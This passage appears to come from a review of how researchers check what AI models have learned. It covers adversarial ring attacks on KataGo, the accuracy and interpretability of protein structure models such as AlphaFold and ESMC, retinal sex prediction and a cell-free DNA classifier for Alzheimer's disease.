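Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences. They first attacked later versions of KataGo, which had trained on many more ring positions. They then ran nine rounds in which a defender learned to beat the latest attacker and the attacker learned to beat the new defender. Finally, they tried a different type of network, training a vision transformer to play Go at about the level of top professionals. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu had suggested that such a network might learn a local method of judging groups that fails on large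 ones. A vision transformer can compare distant parts of the board more directly.

| Defended system | Simulations per move | New attacker's wins |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

All four attackers in the table used some version of the ring. To a person, the versions differ only slightly and are equally easy to defend against, but a network that had learned to handle one often failed against the next. An attacker trained from an early starting point against the nine-round defender also rediscovered the ring. Its training took less than 5% of the compute used to train the defender. It won 81% of games when the defender ran 512 simulations per move, but only 4% when the defender ran 4,096.

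The team found a different weakness in the December 2023 version of KataGo. The engine needlessly gives away two stones as if it could capture one back, but the rule against repeating a position forbids the recapture. This attack won 91% of games at 512 simulations, but won less often when KataGo searched more.

The defences did increase the computation needed for an attack. They also showed that convolutional networks are not the only cause of the weakness, so Tseng and colleagues suspect training by self-play. An engine that plays only against itself never faces an opponent that tries to capture the ring, because that opponent has the same blind spot. No one seems to have since published a defence that withstands newly trained attackers. Morse says that KataGo's community still collects positions that the engine misjudges and trains it on them.

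### What winning confirms

An engine's results measure how well it does on average over the positions that its games produce:

average error = Σ *p*(*s*) · *e*(*s*)

Here *p*(*s*) is how often position *s* comes up, and *e*(*s*) is how wrong the engine is about it. If threatened rings made up one position in a million, an engine could be completely wrong about all of them and its average error would hardly change. The attacker succeeded by making these positions common. An engine's wins therefore confirm its judgement only in positions like those in its games.

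This limit has little effect on the studies of professionals, because they scored the early moves of ordinary games, where the engines are extensively trained and large rings are rare. It matters more for a single surprising judgement in an unusual position, where people might learn something new from an engine.

Agreement between engines is only a partial check, because they tend to share a training method. Attacks with the ring have also worked against FineArt, ELF OpenGo and Sai. Exact solutions would be better, but in Go they exist only for small boards and some endgames. *Analyzing KataGo*, a thesis from the University of Alberta, had KataGo play endgame positions against a program that solves them exactly. KataGo succeeded in 90.8% of the matches, so even its endgame play is sometimes imperfect.

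A more demanding check is to let an opponent search for a refutation. In the ring positions, this shows that the engine is wrong, because the opponent captures the stones. If the search fails, the engine's judgement is more credible but not proven. KataGo had been public for about three years, and many professionals were using it, before anyone exploited its weakness in ring positions.

The ring is also a case where an accurate report of KataGo's state could be wrong about the board. If KataGo's network represents a doomed group as safe, a direct translator would say that the group is safe, while a human simulator would correctly say that it is in danger.

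## Protein models: predictions checked by experiment, principles still unclear

Models that predict the shapes of proteins are easier to check than Go engines, because an experiment can measure the shape. A protein is a chain of amino acids, which come in twenty common kinds. The chain folds into a three-dimensional structure that largely determines what the protein does. The models take the sequence of amino acids and output a position for each atom.

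No expert can work out a protein's structure by reading its sequence, so people have no prediction of their own to compare with the model's. They can still find out whether the model was right by measuring the structure, though measuring a single one may take months, according to *AlphaFold two years on* (Kovalevskiy, Mateos-Garcia and Tunyasuvunakool, 2024), a review from Google DeepMind.

### What the models take from evolution

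*Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes AlphaFold 2, usually called AlphaFold. Before it predicts a structure, AlphaFold gathers the sequences of related proteins and lines them up position by position in a multiple sequence alignment. If two amino acids press against each other in the folded protein and a mutation makes one larger, the protein may stop working unless the other becomes smaller. Over many generations the two positions tend to change together, and this co-evolution is a clue that they are close in space. According to *ESM*, a Latent Space podcast page, AlphaFold tends to do poorly on antibodies because they mutate too quickly to have useful alignments.

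A protein language model needs no alignment. During training, ESM-2, a widely used example, sees sequences with about 15% of their amino acids hidden and learns to predict them from the rest, as *Interpreting Latent Protein Language Model Features with Geometric Annotations* (2026) explains. If *M* is the set of hidden positions, training makes this quantity small:

loss = −Σ log *p*(*x*ᵢ | the visible amino acids), for every position *i* in *M*

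The formula contains nothing about shape, but a hidden amino acid is easier to guess if you know what it touches. Yoo, in *Language Modeling Materializes a World Model of Protein Biology*, describes a test of ESMC, a successor to ESM-2 trained on 2.8 billion sequences. Researchers fitted a simple classifier to ESMC's attention patterns using only 20 examples, then used it to predict contacts between amino acids at least 24 positions apart in 20,775 other examples. The classifier's precision rose with the language model's size and training compute.

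A folding program such as ESMFold uses the language model's activations instead of an alignment. Roughly speaking, AlphaFold looks up a protein's relatives for each prediction, while the language model must have learned the relevant information from them in training.

The best-known test of structure prediction is CASP, a blind competition that began in 1994. Teams predict structures whose measurements are not yet public, so nobody can fit a program to the answers. The main score averages the percentages of amino acids that a prediction places within 1, 2, 4 and 8 ångströms of their measured positions:

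GDT_TS = (*P*₁ + *P*₂ + *P*₄ + *P*₈) / 4

An ångström (Å) is a ten-billionth of a metre, somewhat less than the distance between two bonded carbon atoms. A score above 90 counts as close to experimental quality. Programs rarely scored that high before CASP14 in 2020, when AlphaFold did so on most targets.

Newer models also predict how proteins fit together. Biohub (2026), the non-profit that released ESMC, reports that its folding program ESMFold2 leads standard benchmarks for protein complexes. For antibodies bound to their targets, Neurohive's *ESM Cambrian* gives a success rate of 50% for ESMFold2, working from a single sequence, and 47% for AlphaFold 3, which uses alignments. ESMFold2 is not fully independent of alignments, however, because its developers also trained it on structures predicted by AlphaFold 2, according to Latent Space.

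### Comparing predictions with crystals

Researchers can also test a prediction against experimental data. In X-ray crystallography, a protein crystal scatters X-rays, and a computer turns the resulting pattern into a map of where the electrons are. The computer also needs the phases of the waves, which the detector can't record. Crystallographers often get around this with molecular replacement, which starts from a similar known structure. It usually works only if the starting model matches about half of the true structure to within 1–2 Å.

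*Accelerating crystal structure determination with iterative AlphaFold prediction* describes a test of molecular replacement using AlphaFold's predictions for 215 proteins. The original teams had needed extra measurements to find the phases, probably because no known structure was close enough. According to Kovalevskiy and colleagues, molecular replacement succeeded in 208 cases, and automatic refinement then produced a good model for 87% of the proteins.

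That is strong evidence that the predictions are roughly right. Terwilliger, Liebschner and colleagues (2023), in *AlphaFold predictions are valuable hypotheses*, checked the details against the 102 best of these maps. The average correlation between map and prediction was 0.56, compared with 0.86 for the structures deposited in the Protein Data Bank, the public archive. Part of that gap is expected because people had built the deposited structures to fit the same X-ray data. But the maps were made by starting with AlphaFold's predictions and never using the deposited structures, and this should have favoured AlphaFold.

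A protein can also take a slightly different shape in a different crystal, so Terwilliger and colleagues compared pairs of structures of the same protein from crystals with different packing. The two structures in a pair typically differed by 0.6 Å, while AlphaFold's predictions differed from the deposited structures by 1.0 Å. Much of the excess was gradual distortion. Predicted distances between neighbouring parts of a protein were off by about 0.1 Å, and those between parts about 50 Å apart were off by 0.7 Å.

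AlphaFold gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, called pLDDT. It estimates how closely the local distances between atoms will match the real structure, so a score of 90 doesn't mean a 90% chance of being right. DeepMind's own tests found that the score was as likely to be too low as too high, and that its correlation with actual accuracy was 0.76. Terwilliger and colleagues measured the errors at each level of confidence:

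| Confidence score | Median error | Positions off by more than 2 Å |
|---|---|---|
| Above 90 | 0.6 Å | 10% |
| 80–90 | 1.1 Å | 22% |
| 70–80 | 1.5 Å | 33% |
| Below 70 | 3.5 Å | 77% |
| Same protein in two crystals | 0.3 Å | 5% |

The confidence score is informative, but one in ten of the positions predicted with the most confidence is badly wrong. In one protein, a stretch of six amino acids predicted with very high confidence lay mostly outside the electron density, which the deposited structure followed closely. Errors of this size matter little to someone comparing distantly related proteins, but they can mislead someone working out how a drug fits into a binding pocket.

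Side chains, the parts that distinguish one amino acid from another, were less reliable than the backbone. Among amino acids with a score of at least 70, 20% of the predicted side chains differed substantially from the deposited ones, and 7% were clearly incompatible with the maps. Between two crystals of the same protein, the figures were 6% and 2%. The errors also affected amino acids that biologists care about. Of 733 that the original papers discussed by name, AlphaFold clearly misplaced the side chains of 53, also 7%.

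These proteins were fairly easy for AlphaFold. Its score was above 90 for 86% of the amino acids in the sample, compared with only 36% in human proteins. Some of the other amino acids in human proteins are in disordered regions, which have no fixed shape, so a low score is correct there.

When a prediction and a deposited structure disagree, the deposited structure can be wrong. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe a structure from electron microscopy in which a section of the chain appeared to be shifted by some positions. A model rebuilt with help from AlphaFold fit the same data well. Researchers could use the experimental map to settle the disagreement without having to trust AlphaFold.

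### Physics or family resemblance

Measurements show how accurate a prediction is, but not what the model had to learn to make it. A chain tends to settle into a shape with low energy, so in principle the sequence and the laws of physics determine the structure:

structure ≈ the shape *s* with the lowest energy *E*(*s*, *x*) for the sequence *x*

Someone who knew *E* could compare two candidate shapes easily, but would still have an enormous number of shapes to search.

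In *State-of-the-Art Estimation of Protein Model Accuracy Using AlphaFold* (2022), Roney and Ovchinnikov argue that AlphaFold has learned an approximation to the energy function *E* and uses co-evolution to find the right region to search. To test this, they withheld the related sequences and gave AlphaFold a protein's sequence and a decoy, a candidate structure that might be good or bad. They combined several of AlphaFold's outputs into one confidence score and used it to rank the decoys. Kovalevskiy and colleagues report that the ranking had an average correlation of 0.925 with the true order, where 1 would be perfect. This was better than the energy function in Rosetta, an established modelling program, and DeepAccNet, a network for judging structures.

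So AlphaFold can identify a good match between sequence and shape without information about related proteins. It is less clear whether it does this through anything like physics. It was trained on the Protein Data Bank, so it might separate good decoys from bad ones just by how closely they resemble real proteins in general.

Other evidence shows how much AlphaFold depends on related sequences. Roney and Ovchinnikov themselves say that accuracy drops considerably without co-evolutionary data. Kovalevskiy and colleagues add that when the alignment carries a strong signal, AlphaFold tends to ignore a structure supplied as a template. Using only some of the related sequences can make it predict a different shape for the same protein. Leaving sequences out doesn't change the energy of the chain, so a predictor that simply minimised energy would give the same answer each time. But some proteins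 have more than one stable shape, and the alignment may just be steering AlphaFold towards one of them.

Artificial proteins make a useful test because they have no natural evolutionary history. *In silico evolution of globular protein folds from random sequences* describes 200 proteins produced by a computer simulation of evolution. Database searches found few or no relatives, yet AlphaFold 3 had an average confidence above 80 for 83 of them. One of the others had a fold not found in any known natural protein. ESMFold's confidence in it was 91.1 and AlphaFold 3's was 41.6. When the researchers gave AlphaFold 3 an alignment of related sequences from the simulation, its confidence rose to 95.9.

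Roney and Ovchinnikov's theory would explain the low score as a failed search, in which AlphaFold 3 never got near the right shape. The score could also mean that the model has little information besides co-evolution to use when a fold is unfamiliar. These numbers are confidence scores, and only a measured structure could show whether the protein would fold that way at all. Some experimental evidence supports AlphaFold, since crystallographers have used its prediction to solve the structure of a protein that people designed from scratch.

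Binding sites allow a more direct test of whether a model has learned physics. A researcher can mutate a pocket until the molecule it normally holds no longer fits, or has nothing to hold it in place. A model that follows physics should then place the molecule elsewhere or give its prediction a lower confidence score. If it keeps putting the molecule in the same place, it is probably relying on similar proteins from its training data. The test can't be run on AlphaFold 2, which leaves out bound molecules, but later models such as AlphaFold 3 and Boltz-1 include them.

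The decoy experiment therefore suggests only that AlphaFold is better at evaluating a shape than at finding one unaided. Even if AlphaFold does contain an energy function, nobody has written it down in a form a biophysicist could use.

### Splitting a model into features

To find out what else protein models have learned, researchers have turned to the sparse autoencoder, which Lin and colleagues' study of Leela used in a related form. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give a common version. The autoencoder turns a vector of activations **x** into a longer vector **z**, keeps only the *K* largest entries, and tries to rebuild **x** from them:

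**z** = TopK(*W*₁(**x** − **b**) + **c**)

**x̂** = *W*₂**z** + **b**

Training adjusts the matrices *W*₁ and *W*₂ and the constants **b** and **c** to reduce the reconstruction error, ‖**x** − **x̂**‖². Each entry of **z** is a feature, and researchers interpret it by looking at the amino acids where it is most active.

Simon and Zou (2024), in *InterPLM*, applied the method to ESM-2. They found up to 2,548 interpretable features per layer, corresponding to as many as 143 known concepts, such as binding sites and structural motifs. Other features were coherently active but matched nothing in the databases, and they had a language model propose descriptions for these. Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) also studied ESM-2 and found that some features are generic and others are specific to particular protein families. Using linear probes on the features, they identified sequence patterns that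 biologists already knew to affect properties such as heat stability. Some equally predictive features had no known role, and the team suggests that these may reflect unknown mechanisms.

The same approach works on protein-folding programs. *Structure, Not Sequence* (2026) reports that in ESMFold, the part of the network that represents pairs of amino acids is 91% geometric, according to labels from a language model.

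The largest set of labelled features comes from ESMC. At each amino acid, the autoencoder represents the 2,560 activations in the language model's 60th layer with 64 active features out of a possible 16,384. That is too many to label by hand, so Biohub used a group of GPT-5 agents. According to Yoo, the agents look at proteins where a feature is highly active, propose a description, and check it on proteins they have not yet seen, repeating the process until the description passes. *Interpretable enzyme function prediction via sparse autoencoder features of ESMC* (Hu, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) lists the results by category, including 3,096 features for structural motifs, 2,984 for binding sites and 1,189 for catalysis.

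Researchers chose the number 16,384, so it is not a count of ESMC's concepts. Biohub's *ESMC Sparse Autoencoders* explains that a small autoencoder may have one feature for all metal-binding sites, while a larger one can have separate features for zinc, iron and calcium. Liu, Lei and colleagues (2025) warn in *ProtSAE* that one feature often mixes several unrelated concepts, and a short label can easily hide this.

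Hu and colleagues used the features to predict which of 161 classes of reaction an enzyme catalyses. They fitted a simple classifier to 3,894 enzymes and tested it on 974. The classifier was 78.9% accurate when it used only which features were active, and 85.6% accurate when it also used the strength of each feature. BLASTp, which searches for the most similar known sequence, was 80.5% accurate. BLASTp found no match for 123 proteins, and for these the feature classifier's top five predictions included the right class 62.1% of the time.

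The features evidently carry information about function that a search for similar sequences misses. But the classifier used the features' activity, not GPT-5's descriptions, so its success doesn't show that the descriptions are correct.

### What a label predicts

In *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders*, Jedryszek and Crook (2026) directly tested descriptions of features in Boltz-1, an open-source protein structure predictor. They gave a language model odd-one-out puzzles for 141 features from a layer near the middle of Boltz-1's main network. Each puzzle showed four stretches of protein where a feature was active and one where it was not, and the language model had to find the exception. Random guessing would be right 20% of the time. The language model was right at least half the time for 17 of the features.

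It did this largely by identifying which amino acid each feature marked. It got 34.3% of all the puzzles right, while a simple rule that compared only the highlighted amino acids got 36.3%. The rule also passed 16 of the same 17 features.

In a separate step, the language model wrote a one-sentence description of each feature, and Jedryszek and Crook turned it into a prediction. If a feature marks amino acids that hold a zinc atom, for instance, it should be active at recorded zinc-binding sites more often than chance would allow. Zinc usually binds to cysteine and histidine, so a feature that marked every histidine would look better on this test than it deserved. To prevent this, they compared each feature only with amino acids of the kind that its label named:

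enrichment = (share of zinc sites among the cysteines and histidines that the feature marks) / (share of zinc sites among all cysteines and histidines)

A value of 1 would mean that the feature is unrelated to zinc. Four zinc features had values between 6 and 13. Another feature marked a histidine in a short motif found in kinases, enzymes that attach phosphate groups to other molecules. It marked 9 of the 23 copies of the motif in the data, and its enrichment among histidines was 114.

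All 17 descriptions named the right amino acid, which the language model could read from the examples. Of the 16 testable claims about context, such as a role in binding zinc, 11 held up. A description can therefore sound convincing and name the right amino acid but be wrong about the biology. Removing the proteins the language model saw when writing the descriptions did not change any verdict.

The answers came from Swiss-Prot, a curated database, so the test can confirm only what somebody has already recorded. Jedryszek and Crook did no laboratory work, and they leave open whether Boltz-1 uses these features when it predicts a structure.

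### Known biology, missing entries and new claims

Most of what researchers have found in these models is known biology, such as zinc sites and kinase motifs, which already have laboratory support from the work that put them into the databases. *Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* also compares the features with laboratory data they were not fitted to. The data come from deep mutational scans, which measure the effects of many mutations to one protein. The more positions at which a mutation silenced a feature for a known function, the more the protein's function was impaired in the laboratory. This is good evidence that the features track something real.

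A model can also supply a fact that is missing from the records. In Benchling's *Behind the Model*, the Biohub researcher Sal Candido describes TMEM65, a protein that is linked to mitochondrial disease and whose function was unknown. ESMC's features for it resembled those of proteins that carry ions across membranes. Other researchers have found in experiments that TMEM65 exchanges sodium and calcium. Candido presents this as confirming the model's suggestion, but he doesn't say whether anyone had recorded the suggestion before the experiments. Without such a record, the example is weaker evidence than a CASP prediction.

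Predicted structures have led to a clearer success of this kind. Researchers studying a transporter in mycobacteria saw an unidentified component in their electron microscope data. They searched AlphaFold's database for a protein of that shape and found a candidate called LucB. When they then purified the transporter in the laboratory, LucB came out with it.

Claims of new biology have the least support when they rest on features alone. The unexplained features that Adams and colleagues describe are hypotheses. Hu and colleagues list 169,859 groups of poorly understood proteins as possible enzymes, none of them tested. They found these groups by searching existing annotations for enzyme-related keywords, so the number doesn't measure what ESMC has discovered. The ESM Atlas, Biohub's map of 6.8 billion proteins, places the gene-editing proteins of the CRISPR system near Fanzor, a more recently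 discovered editor, and near some uncharacterised proteins. Similar features don't prove that the uncharacterised proteins can edit genes, though Candido thinks there is a lot of biology to find in this part of the map.

Biohub used ESMFold2 to design proteins and then tested them in the laboratory. Between 36% and 88% of the small proteins attached to their intended targets, depending on the target, as did 15–29% of the antibody-like designs. These experiments show that the model can find sequences that bind their targets, but they don't test whether a description such as "zinc-binding site" is true of a feature.

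New knowledge has come more readily from the outputs of structure predictors. Kovalevskiy and colleagues describe work on midnolin, a protein that helps cells break down other proteins. AlphaFold predicted that two parts of midnolin close around a strand of the target protein. When researchers altered or deleted that strand in several targets, midnolin no longer bound them. Biologists could see from the predicted structure which part to change, without knowing how AlphaFold had arrived at the prediction.

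Researchers disagree about how much new biology the models already contain. Onkar Gujral, who led a 2025 study of protein features, told MIT News that people might learn new biology from opening up the models "at some point", when the models are much more powerful. Candido thinks the models have probably already learned things that scientists don't know.

### What an unlabelled feature might be

A feature that matches nothing in the databases may reflect something people do not yet know, or it may be an accident of training the autoencoder. Researchers can check by training a second autoencoder and seeing whether the feature reappears. *Structure tokens sharpen the feature vocabulary of protein language models* compares features across two models, ESM-2 and ESM-3, and finds that 78% converge, compared with 14.2% by chance. Features that appear in both models are unlikely to be noise, but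 they could still reflect a quirk shared by the models' training data.

Unstable features can still be meaningful. Jedryszek and Crook matched each Boltz-1 feature with its closest counterparts in two other autoencoders. All four zinc features and the kinase feature fell below their threshold for stability, so discarding unstable features as noise would have lost some of the best findings.

A stable feature can still be an artefact, because databases contain many near-copies of well-studied proteins and a feature may mark a family that researchers happen to have sequenced often. Rezaei Jafari, Lazard and colleagues (2026), in *Attribution-Based Diagnostics for Single-Cell Foundation Models*, discuss a similar risk in models of gene activity, which can make accurate predictions by using shortcuts. Biologists rarely know the full network of genes that regulate one another, so the team simulated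 cells with a 128-gene network they had specified themselves and could check what a model had learned against that network. Simulation is a good test of an interpretation method, but it can't show that a feature of ESMC corresponds to anything in a living cell.

Peng and colleagues recommend sparse autoencoders for finding "unknown" concepts, meaning concepts that the researcher did not specify in advance. Someone who sees such a concept may already be familiar with it. For a feature to count as knowledge that people lack, an expert would have to search the literature and find no record of it, and an experiment would then have to confirm the effect.

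| Possible explanation | How to check it | What the check requires |
|---|---|---|
| Noise from the autoencoder | Train another one and look for the feature | Computing time |
| Information that the model does not use | Change the feature and see whether the predictions change | Computing time |
| Known biology without a database entry | Search the literature and related databases | An expert's time |
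| New biology | Alter the amino acids in a real protein and measure the effect | Laboratory work, often for months |

The first two checks are about as easy as they are for a chess engine. The last has no equivalent in games, where the rules determine the result. The researchers who attacked KataGo could play a thousand games to see whether their method worked. A mutational scan reduces the work by testing many changes at once, but it needs an experiment that can measure the relevant function, and for an unlabelled feature nobody knows which function that is. Medical models that use unidentified cues pose a similar problem.

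Machine-written labels make it easier to choose which features to test, but they may also be biased towards what people already believe. Candido reports that a language model can make good guesses about an unknown protein's function from the descriptions of its active features. This makes the language model a simple reporter, which turns ESMC's internal state into statements about the protein. The GPT-5 agents that wrote the descriptions had access to Swiss-Prot's annotations. If the database is wrong about a type of protein, the descriptions may repeat the error even where ESMC represents the protein correctly. The reporter would then behave like a human simulator. It might also act as an independent solver and reach a good answer from its own knowledge of biology. A reporter trained directly on activations, as researchers have tried with chess engines, would not depend on these descriptions.

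## Retinal photographs and blood DNA: accurate predictions from unknown cues

Some medical predictions are easy to check against a patient's record, even when no doctor knows what in the data makes them possible. The best-known case is a network that predicts a person's sex from a photograph of the retina. A newer model detects Alzheimer's disease from DNA in the blood, and researchers have proposed an explanation of what it detects. Patient records can confirm such predictions, but they can't confirm an explanation of how a model makes them.

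### Telling sex from the back of the eye

A retinal photograph shows the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye; the blood vessels that branch out from the disc; and the fovea, a small pit that provides the sharpest vision. Poplin, Varadarajan and colleagues trained networks on photographs from 284,335 patients for *Predicting Cardiovascular Risk Factors from Retinal Fundus Photographs using Deep Learning* (2017; published in *Nature Biomedical Engineering* in 2018). They wanted to predict heart disease, and sex was one of several risk factors they tried to predict from the images.

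On new patients from both of their sources, the network predicted sex with an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.97. This measure is the chance that a model ranks a random pair, one person from each group, in the right order:

AUC = *P*(score of a random man > score of a random woman)

Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The network's score of 0.97 means that, given one retinal photograph from a man and one from a woman, it would pick out the man's 97% of the time. Delavari, Ozturan and colleagues (2023), in *Artificial intelligence, explainability, and the scientific method*, gave 26 ophthalmologists the same task with 100 pairs. They were right 51.6% of the time, which is no better than chance.

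Other teams have confirmed that networks can predict sex from retinal photographs, though less well for some patients. Korot, Pontikos and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, reached an AUC of 0.93 with a tool that requires no programming. On 252 photographs from Moorfields Eye Hospital in London, their model was right 85.4% of the time when the fovea was healthy and 69.4% when it was diseased. Munk, Kurmann and colleagues (2021), in *Assessment of patient specific information in the wild on fundus photography*, reached an AUC of only 0.80 on a varied group of clinic patients.

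Even here, the labels used to check the predictions aren't perfect. For one photograph in Korot and colleagues' main test, the recorded sex differed from the person's genetic sex. The model predicted the genetic sex, which counted as an error.

### Looking for the cue

Poplin and colleagues made maps of the image areas that most affected each prediction. The maps for sex mainly highlighted the optic disc. Such a map shows the location but not whether the disc's size, its colour or the vessels around it matter. The maps also came from smaller, less accurate networks trained separately, so the main network may have used other cues.

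Ophthalmologists suggested that anatomical differences might explain how networks predict sex from retinal photographs. Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues (2020), in *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans*, tested some of the proposed explanations with their own network, which predicted sex with 82.9% accuracy. One explanation was that the network detects a patchwork of cells in women's retinas, which forms because each cell switches off one of its two X chromosomes at random. People with Turner syndrome are female but have only one X chromosome, so they should lack the patchwork. The network still classified 33 of 36 photographs from people with the syndrome as female, so the team rejected this explanation.

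They also covered small areas of 120 photographs with grey squares to see how the network's score changed. Covering the area around the optic disc had a strong effect in 80% of the photographs. After looking through hundreds of photographs that the network had classified correctly, they noticed that the angle between certain vessels leaving the disc tends to be narrower in women.

A Japanese team led by Yamashita had already measured features chosen from knowledge of the eye and found differences in vessel angles between the sexes. Their formula, which also used the colour around the disc, had an AUC of 0.78. *Relationship between fundus sex index obtained using color fundus parameters* (2024) reports that a later formula of this kind was right 80.4% of the time and concludes that the known features are insufficient.

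People found the vessel angle hard to use. Dieck and colleagues taught it in an online quiz that gave 50 practice photographs with feedback and then 50 test photographs. The 210 participants averaged 54%, the best scored around 70%, and ophthalmologists did no better than the others.

There may also be no single cue. Dieck and colleagues' processing evened out the colours in their photographs, and their network still worked. But its predictions for raw and processed photographs overlapped little, which suggests that colour carries useful information when available.

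### Fourteen hypotheses about men's and women's eyes

Delavari and colleagues looked for cues more systematically. They trained a network to predict sex from about 3,300 photographs of healthy eyes, far fewer than Poplin and colleagues had, and it reached AUCs of 0.66 and 0.73 on two test sets. They then altered photographs until the network rated them as strongly male or strongly female. The "male" versions gained thick, vessel-like tubes and a sharper optic disc.

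The researchers used these images and maps of the important areas to write 14 hypotheses that a program could check by measurement. One was that men's vessels have more branches. They tested all 14 on 100 new photographs, and nine showed a significant difference. They retested those nine on another 400 photographs, and five were significant again.

The effect sizes below are the difference between the male and female averages, divided by the standard deviation. If the measurements follow a bell curve, someone using one of them alone to pick out the man from a man and a woman would be right in a fraction Φ(*d*/√2) of pairs, where *d* is the effect size and Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

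| Feature in men | Effect size, 100 photographs | Effect size, 400 photographs | Pairs judged correctly by this feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| More vessel junctions and endpoints | 0.98 | 0.30 | 58% |
| More vessel branches | 1.07 | 0.27 | 58% |
| Darker area around the optic disc | 0.35 | 0.24 | 57% |
| Greater total vessel length | 0.79 | 0.21 | 56% |
| More vessel coverage in the upper outer quarter | 0.61 | 0.19 | 55% |

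The differences shrank because the differences that pass in a small first sample are mostly ones that chance has exaggerated. The second sample was meant to correct for this, and it shows that the surviving cues are weak. The last two features also passed only narrowly, with adjusted p-values of 0.045 and 0.048. These values are consistent with a test for a difference in the predicted direction only. A test for a difference in either direction would roughly double them, and neither feature would pass.

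### Fifteen minutes of training

Delavari and colleagues then taught the cues to the 26 ophthalmologists and to 31 people who had never worked with retinal photographs. The training, a short presentation and 50 practice pairs with feedback, took about 15 minutes. Afterwards, the ophthalmologists chose correctly in 65.9% of pairs and the others in 66.2%, up from about 52% in each group. The researchers compare this to telling the sex of day-old chicks, which novices learned to do as well as professionals once someone had told them what to look for.

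The improvement is large and much clearer than that of the grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's concepts, but it is less clear that the five cues account for it. If the cues varied independently, their combined effect size would be the square root of the sum of their squared effect sizes, about 0.55, and perfect use of all five would give 65% correct. Three of the cues describe nearly the same thing, so the real limit is probably lower, and people judging by eye can't measure the cues exactly.

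The participants may therefore have learned something else from the practice pairs, or the test pairs may have shown the cues unusually clearly. A control group that got the practice pairs without the presentation would help distinguish between these explanations.

Delavari and colleagues think people may have learned all the cues their own small network used, since people ended up performing about as well as the network. But 66% is far below the 97% of Poplin and colleagues' network, and nobody has explained the difference.

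### Predicting one thing by way of another

A model can also predict an outcome correctly by detecting a confounder, which is something linked to both the data and the outcome but has little to do with what people hope to learn from the model. For example, if mascara showed up in retinal photographs, it could reveal a person's sex even if male and female retinas did not differ.

Men have much more testosterone than women, so a network that recognises sex from retinal photographs can predict testosterone fairly well without detecting any effect of the hormone. *Age and sex affect deep learning prediction of cardiometabolic risk factors* (2020) describes training models on men and women separately to check for this, and concludes that the testosterone model was really predicting sex.

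Poplin and colleagues' network predicted heart attacks and similar events over the next five years with an AUC of 0.70, while age alone gave 0.66. Their networks could estimate age to within about three years, which may explain much of the accuracy in predicting heart disease.

### Alzheimer's disease and DNA in the blood

Dying cells release DNA into the blood, where it is called cell-free DNA. Inside a cell, DNA winds around protein cores. About 147 base pairs, the units of DNA length, wrap around each core, and about 20 more link it to the next, according to *Cell-free DNA size deconvolution resolves nucleosomal origins and reveals tumor-associated fragmentomic alterations* (2026). Enzymes cut exposed DNA more easily than wrapped DNA, so the most common fragment is about 167 base pairs long.

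Fragments also carry methyl groups, small chemical marks whose pattern differs between cell types. Researchers looking for signs of Alzheimer's disease had mostly studied these marks.

The company Prima Mente trained a model called Pleiades on 1.9 trillion tokens of human DNA, in which each token is a DNA letter or a methyl group. The largest version has 7 billion parameters and learned partly by predicting the next token. To detect Alzheimer's disease, the company added a classifier that combines Pleiades' representations of a patient's DNA fragments, first by region of the genome and then for the whole patient. The company trained this classifier on DNA from the blood of 81 people in an Oxford University study, about half of whom had been diagnosed with the disease.

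Nobody knew which signals the classifier was using. Goodfire, a company that sells tools for examining AI models, investigated this with Prima Mente and published *Using Interpretability to Identify a Novel Class of Alzheimer's Biomarkers* in January 2026. They found that linear probes could accurately read both methylation and fragment length from Pleiades' last layer, but recovered less about where in the genome a fragment came from.

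To find out which of this information affected the diagnosis, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder, as others have done with protein models. They then used gradients to estimate how much a small change in each feature would change the output. Nine features accounted for most of the classifier's performance. All nine were strongly correlated with fragment length, although the researchers had expected methylation to matter most.

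They also report that Pleiades represents lengths along a U-shaped curve with special points at biologically important values. This evidence is harder to assess because the study describes the curvature near 167 base pairs as a minimum in one place and a peak in another.

### A classifier with eleven measurements

Goodfire and Prima Mente next tested whether they could detect the disease from fragment lengths without Pleiades. They computed seven length statistics, such as the median and the share of very short fragments, in each of 354 regions of the genome, which gave 2,478 candidate measurements. They repeatedly resampled the 81 people and kept the 11 measurements that their procedure selected at least 90% of the time. They then combined these 11 using logistic regression, which turns a weighted sum into a probability.

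They tested it on 25 people from another group of participants, called OPTIMA, and compared it with classifiers built in the same way from other measurements:

| Measurements | AUC on 25 people | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fragment length | 0.78 | 0.56–0.95 |
| Methylation | 0.55 | 0.29–0.79 |
| Estimated cell type of origin | 0.54 | 0.31–0.78 |
| All three | 0.84 | 0.66–0.97 |

The intervals overlap so much that it is uncertain whether fragment length predicts better than methylation. With only 25 people, one person can change the AUC a lot. If 12 of them were patients, there would be 12 × 13 = 156 pairs of a patient and a healthy person, and moving one patient from the top of the ranking to the bottom would lower the AUC by 13/156, or about 0.08.

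The training group was also small for selecting from 2,478 measurements. Resampling removes measurements that depend on a few individuals, but it can't detect a coincidence present across the whole group. The test on OPTIMA is therefore the main evidence that the signal is real.

### How new the finding was

Goodfire goes too far in calling fragment length a "novel class" of biomarker for Alzheimer's disease and saying that earlier research had not linked the two. *Circulating Cell-free DNA Fragmentomics Detection and Beyond* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025), a review published four months earlier, describes an exploratory study in which patients and healthy older people had similar amounts of cell-free DNA, but patients had significantly less of it at lengths of about 166 and 500 base pairs. Another 2025 review, *Recent Advances and Future Directions in Alzheimer’s Disease Genetic Research*,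 also mentions fragment patterns as a possible way to diagnose the disease.

*Advancing Personalized Medicine in Alzheimer's Disease* (2025), however, reports median fragment lengths of 167 base pairs in 35 patients and 165 in 35 healthy people, a difference that was not statistically significant. A median over all fragments could miss changes in particular regions of the genome, which the new classifier measures. Other researchers had already studied fragment lengths in cancer and stroke. Pleiades therefore led the researchers to a known kind of measurement that few people had tried for Alzheimer's, and the region-by-region analysis appears to be new.

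### Age, meals and test tubes

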